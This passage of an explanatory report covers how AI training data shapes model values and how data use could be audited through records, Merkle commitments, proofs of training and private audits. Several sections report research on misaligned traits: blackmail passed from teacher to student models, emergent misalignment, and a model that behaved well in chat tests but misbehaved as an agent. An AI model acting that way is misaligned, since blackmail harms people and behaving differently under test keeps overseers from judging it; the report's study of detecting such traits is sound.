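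The team then focused on the 734 requests where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these requests with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year. Deleting the requests had almost no effect, apparently because milder signs of the trait in the other answers were enough to cause the confusion. The results were similar for blackmail, where the team used 540 requests that involved role-play.

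This is a serious problem for attribution, because most methods estimate what happens when data is removed. By that standard, the 734 examples had almost no influence, but changing the author of their answers eliminated the trait. The cause was Gemini's authorship, which the examples shared with much of the other data. Google DeepMind thinks ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, since the teacher and student started from different weights. It still can't identify which features of the answers transmit the traits.

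### What records would an auditor need?

Copies of the training text are clearly not enough. An auditor investigating a model's values would also want:

- **The source of each synthetic or rated example.** This includes the model that wrote or ranked it, that model's system prompt and the base model it came from. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.
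- **The selection rules.** The auditor needs to know what the developer rejected and why, and which tokens it left out of the loss.
- **The order of training, with saved models from between the stages.** Liu and colleagues' partisan models show why the last dataset alone can mislead.
- **The instructions to human raters and automated graders.** For reinforcement learning, the auditor also needs a sample of the answers that earned high and low rewards.

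With these records, an auditor could repeat Google DeepMind's experiment by retraining from a saved model on a different teacher's answers. That would take far less computation than repeating pretraining.

Very little of this is public. The EU's template requires developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data, which helps in tracing a model's values, but it doesn't require them to disclose system prompts or selection rules.

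### Do secret contracts hide the sources of values?

A confidential licence for a newspaper's archive probably hides little about a model's values. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by adding text on a single theme that made up 1 per cent of the training data. An archive of 5 million articles, at 1,000 tokens each, would make up 0.05 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus and express many views. The archive could matter more if the developer repeated it often or saved it for the end of pretraining, since Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from the last tenth of the run. Evidence of either would be in the developer's training records, and probably not in the licence.

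Annotation contracts differ from licensing deals because the developer is commissioning judgements. It hires a firm to write demonstrations or rate answers, and it normally tells the workers how to do so. The instructions might cover when to refuse a request, what counts as a balanced answer on abortion, or whether honesty matters more than kindness. Readers would learn more about the values the developer intended from a few pages of these instructions than from a list of every newspaper it had licensed.

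The two kinds of contract also protect different parties' secrets. A publisher may insist on confidentiality to protect its position in other negotiations. In an annotation contract, the most revealing document, the instructions to annotators, usually belongs to the developer, which could publish it without asking anyone. The annotation firm has its own secrets, such as its prices and how it recruits experts, but someone auditing a model's values hardly needs those. The main exception is when a firm writes its own instructions, makes a dataset from them, and sells it to several developers, who may never see the instructions.

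#### What rating guidelines have shown

Some developers used to publish this material. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included the company's instructions to the people who rated answers. Raters were to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model. Someone who had seen only the evaluation rules would have misunderstood what the ratings taught the model. The raters agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, so the instructions left much to individual judgement.

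Anthropic left even more to the raters of its early preference data, explaining in a paper from the same year that it had let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. An auditor would therefore learn little about the dataset's values from the instructions, and more from who the workers were and how they chose. This dataset is one of the two that barely changed the models in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, so an auditor with limited time should probably look at the demonstrations first.

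Leaked rules caused more embarrassment in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that told staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training its AI products. The document permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The public could object to the rule without waiting for an attribution study. But the leak couldn't show how many training examples or ratings had followed the rule, or whether it had changed what Meta's models did.

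Companies have good reasons to withhold parts of such guidelines. Detailed rules about weapons or hacking could help people phrase requests that get past a model's safeguards, and the examples given to raters may contain private conversations. These reasons don't apply to the general priorities, which Anthropic and OpenAI already publish.

### Could testing a model replace data records?

Many people would argue that none of these records are necessary, because a model's values matter only through what it does, and anyone can test that. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Outsiders can run such tests on a released model without seeing a contract or a training file. Subliminal learning strengthens the argument, since asking a model its favourite animal can reveal a preference that nobody could find by reading the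 lists of numbers it was trained on. Similarly, Wang and colleagues detected emergent misalignment with only 44 prompts.

A test can easily miss a trait, though, if it doesn't recreate the conditions in which the model learned it. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a model learned a preference for wolves while its system prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Before this training, it mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 98 per cent when tested with the same system prompt, 13 per cent with no system prompt, and 1 per cent with a system prompt that identified it as Qwen. The last two tests would therefore have shown little or no sign of the preference.

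The values a model shows also depend on how it is tested. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but brought up their teacher's favourite animal when they wrote stories. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a more worrying case from Anthropic's research, in which safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

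Models can also get similar results for different reasons. Liu and colleagues compared models that ended up favouring Republican answers. A prompt meant to override that preference changed 10 per cent of the answers from models that had been neutral after the first stage of training, but only 2 per cent from models that had favoured Republicans all along. A test without the prompt would have shown little difference between the two groups, whereas their training history gave some indication that they would respond differently.

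Tests are still better evidence of whether a model has a particular trait, because reading the training data does not reliably predict how the model will behave. Records are more useful for deciding which of the many possible tests to run. If an auditor knows that the demonstrations came from a model that resorts to blackmail, it makes sense to test the new model for blackmail, using the system prompts that the developer used in training.

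Records also help after a test has found something wrong. If a model is partisan, the cause might be another model that wrote its demonstrations, an early dataset whose effects later training failed to correct, or a grader's instructions. Each cause would need a different remedy, and an outsider who can only question the finished model would have trouble telling them apart.

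## Could auditors check the data while the contracts stay confidential?

An investigator can use a developer's records even if the public never sees them. The developer could show them to a regulator, answer owners' questions one at a time, keep a sealed copy for the courts, or publish a list of its suppliers and their works without the prices. It could also combine these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
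|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | A regulator or accredited auditor reads the contracts and data, and the public reads its conclusions | Whether the licences cover the data the auditor saw | Whether the auditor saw everything |
| Query service | An owner learns whether the developer found a particular work | The developer's answer, which the owner may be able to challenge in court | Whether the search was honest and thorough |
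| Sealed record | Nobody, until a court opens it | What the developer recorded at the time | Anything it never recorded |
| Public list without prices | Everyone learns the suppliers and works | What the developer says it licensed | Whether it trained on those works, and what it took without a licence |

### Reading the records in private

A confidential audit could answer most provenance questions. For example, an auditor could check that a newspaper's licence permits training and find the newspaper's archive in the training logs. The auditor would also have to ask the newspaper whether its freelance photographers agreed to the use of their work, because the developer may not know. Defined.ai's confidentiality terms make an exception for regulators, but it might not cover a private auditing firm, so future contracts would need to mention auditors.

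Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so the auditor would have to take samples. If 300 random passages all turn out to have valid permission, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the corpus lacks it. But the pirated books in the Pile would make up only about 0.2 per cent of such a corpus, so a sample of 300 would miss them completely more than half the time. The auditor would need about 1,500 passages to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling can also show that some authors' books lack a licence without identifying the other affected authors, who still could not act on the finding.

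### Answering owners one at a time

A query service suits a novelist better, since she wants to know about one book. California's AB 412 would require developers to offer such a service. An earlier version let developers either publish a list of copyrighted works and their owners or answer requests, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A draft from April 2025, recorded by the bill tracker LegiPlex, gave developers seven days to reply and let owners submit a digital fingerprint of a work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a later version that allows 30 days and lets an owner sue a developer that fails to comply. A committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 412*.

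The software trade group BSA objects that companies often cannot answer such questions. Its *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026) points out that the bill also covers companies that substantially modify a model. The objection is fair from a company that fine-tunes Llama and has never seen Meta's corpus, but it is a poor excuse for Meta. Lawmakers could require the smaller company to forward the request to Meta.

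Even a truthful "no" may mislead, because text searches miss translations and paraphrases. The service could also reveal which works are in the corpus if anyone could submit thousands of titles, which is a good reason to limit it to owners asking about their own works.

### Lists and sealed records

A public list of suppliers and works would help people who don't know they have anything to ask about, while letting sellers keep their prices private. A developer might reasonably delay an entry that would reveal an unreleased product, and describe medical records only in general terms.

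A sealed record protects more secrets but is of no use until there is a dispute. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a similar approach to monitoring AI computing. Equipment records evidence as the work happens, in a form that can't be changed unnoticed, and inspectors later examine random samples on isolated computers. Applied to training data, this would let a developer keep its files and give a court or regulator only a short digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the files but couldn't restore a file the developer had destroyed.

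### How a developer can commit to its data

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any file into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into one. With four articles, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each article to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
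2. It hashes the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
3. It hashes those two results to get the root: R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).
4. It publishes R before training starts.
5. To prove later that article 3 was included, it gives the owner h₄ and h₁₂. The owner hashes her own copy of article 3, combines the result with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and checks that she gets R.

The owner doesn't see the other three articles. The proof stays short as the corpus grows, because each extra level doubles the number of files covered but adds only one hash to the proof. For 20 billion passages, the proof needs 35 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes. To stop people from testing guesses about the other files, the developer should add a secret random number to each file before hashing it, and reveal that number only to the file's owner.

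Xu and colleagues include Merkle trees and a tamper-evident record of training in their pricing scheme. A developer could also hash each file together with its source and licence terms, so that it couldn't change them undetected after a lawsuit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes linking proofs of training to provenance and policy in this way. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a designated authority authenticated a model's dataset, without revealing the contents.

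Hashes also help when a contract requires the buyer to delete the data once the contract ends. The supplier still has its original, and a court could check that file against the root if the developer had kept the other hashes. But the file must match exactly what the developer hashed. If the developer removed adverts from an article first, the publisher's copy would produce a different hash, so the developer should commit to the files both as received and after processing.

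### Did the developer train on what it committed?

A Merkle proof shows that a file was in the committed set, but not that the developer trained on it or used nothing else. A company could publish the root of a fully licensed corpus and then train on pirated books. Proving that the company did train on the licensed corpus would not be enough either. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could first train on a private dataset and then on the approved one.

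*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof of training data", a way for a developer to show a verifier which data trained a model. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and checkpoints saved during training. The hashes of all the data determine a random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document would scramble the order, so the developer couldn't easily invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

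The verifier then uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the text it has just trained on unusually well:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then gradually fade. A document that never causes a jump was probably not used. However, the test can't reveal secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. To find those, the verifier must repeat parts of the training and compare the resulting weights. In tests on GPT-2, this exposed a segment to which the researchers had added 5 per cent of undeclared computer code. Choi and colleagues accept that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

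#### Checking a random 1 per cent of updates

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update instead of occasional checkpoints. For each update, software stores hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state, along with a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the declared data produces the declared change.

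If a developer cheats in k updates, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99ᵏ. A single pirated novel could fit in one update, so it would have a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A pirate library of 20 billion tokens would fill 2,000 updates of 10 million tokens each, and the chance that none of them is checked is about two in a billion. The method is therefore much better at detecting large pirated collections than at answering the novelist's question about her own book.

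Liu and Sharma also make the strong assumption that the developer can't forge or alter the behaviour of the checking program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. They claim protection against undeclared additions even if the verifier has only the model, but against false claims of omission only if the verifier also has the training data.

#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. Data owners would then no longer have to trust a developer's denial that it used their data.

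The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the hypothetical $42 million frontier run discussed earlier would cost about $42 billion.

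*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method would stop a developer from substituting a different model during an audit, but a low loss on an article is weak evidence that the model trained on it, for the same reasons that make membership inference unreliable.

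In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) think proofs of pretraining could become affordable. In their design, the developer publishes Merkle roots of its data, starting weights and architecture, then hashes intermediate results during training. An auditor picks steps at random for the developer to prove. Separate devices record the traffic between the computers, since the developer could otherwise invent consistent hashes for a training run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

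| Approach | Largest scale tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation, plus any repeated segments |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning, in Xia and colleagues' survey | 13 billion parameters, one step at a time | About 1,000 times the original computation |
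| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Not yet built | Estimated 2–10% for a 405-billion-parameter model, before the cost of the proofs |

For the hypothetical frontier run, 1.3 per cent would be about $550,000 and 19 per cent about $8 million, both of which are affordable. But nobody has shown that either method works on a model hundreds of times larger than those tested. For now, a regulator could reasonably require commitments, which cost very little, but not full proofs of training.

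### Why private valuation is harder

Checking whether a developer used a record is a different task from telling suppliers what their records were worth. A valuation score can reveal private information. For example, if a hospital's score for a rare disease is unusually high, someone may be able to infer that a particular patient's case was in the data.

The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that including or excluding one record hardly changes the published result. Formally, for any set of possible results,

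Pr(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it) + δ

and the same has to hold with the two sides exchanged. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 11 per cent more likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 4, it can make the result 55 times as likely.

Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, explain that differential privacy conflicts with valuation because it has to hide the effect of any one record, which a useful score has to measure. They changed one label in a small dataset of handwritten digits and recalculated the Shapley values. With a common sampling method, the largest change in any score was 4.6 times the average score. Under a standard noise mechanism with ε = 1, a supplier with an average score of $10 would receive a figure typically wrong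 by $46 or more.

They also trained a small image classifier with differential privacy and looked at the 100 training examples that had the most influence on each test image. With the simpler of two gradient methods, only 46 to 52 per cent of these were also in the top 100 for a model trained without differential privacy. The overlap was hardly better at ε = 68, which guarantees almost no privacy, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. Finding mislabelled examples still worked reasonably well.

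Paying each owner one total instead of publishing a score for every record should help, and Fu and colleagues think releasing values only to owners could improve the trade-off. But an owner's total can still reveal other people's contracts. If a news archive's Shapley value drops from 3 to 2, its owner could work out that the developer had signed another newspaper with the same stories. Adding enough noise to hide one article wouldn't hide a whole archive, and repeated queries would gradually weaken the protection.

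### What the pilots have tested

The closest thing to a confidential audit of training data took place in 2024. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents held by the research group EleutherAI without reading them. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data. EleutherAI checked the code, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

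The program searched for documents about three harmless or common biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. It found 79 per cent of the known documents about the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* but only 57 per cent of those about influenza, and most of its influenza results were irrelevant. Searching for a licensed article should be easier, because its exact wording is known. More seriously, the evaluator could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the search on the promised data. OpenMined listed that problem as future work, and a published Merkle root would address part of it.

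OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a 2026 pilot in which the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside secure enclaves. These protected parts of a computer can prove which code they are running while hiding the data from the other parties. Google DeepMind couldn't see the test questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (Google DeepMind, 2026). The pilot didn't involve the model's training data, but the same equipment could probably let an auditor search a secret corpus without showing the developer which works it was looking for. No published pilot from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried this on a frontier developer's training data.

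### Do private audits only move the trust?

Sceptics can object that the public would still have to trust the auditor, who may be no more reliable than the developer. This concern is reasonable if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of a similar conflict of interest among companies that privately evaluate AI models and also do business with the laboratories that make them.

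Trusting an auditor instead of the developer can still be worthwhile. A developer may save millions of dollars by falsely denying that it used a book, while a publicly funded auditor gains nothing from the denial and could lose its accreditation for endorsing it. If the developer committed to its data by publishing the root before training, a second auditor or a court can also repeat the audit on the same files and expose a careless or dishonest first report. The auditor could publish its sample size, its methods and the number of unlicensed works it found without revealing any contracts.

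Cryptography reduces the number of people who have to be trusted, but it can't determine what the audit should look for. *Auditor in a box* notes that even with secure equipment, the parties still have to agree on what it should do and what happens when it is wrong. Cryptography can't correct false records either. If a photo agency wrongly tells a developer that all its photographers agreed to AI training, the developer can hash the statement, publish the root and prove years later that nobody altered it. An auditor would have to ask the photographers to discover that the statement was false.
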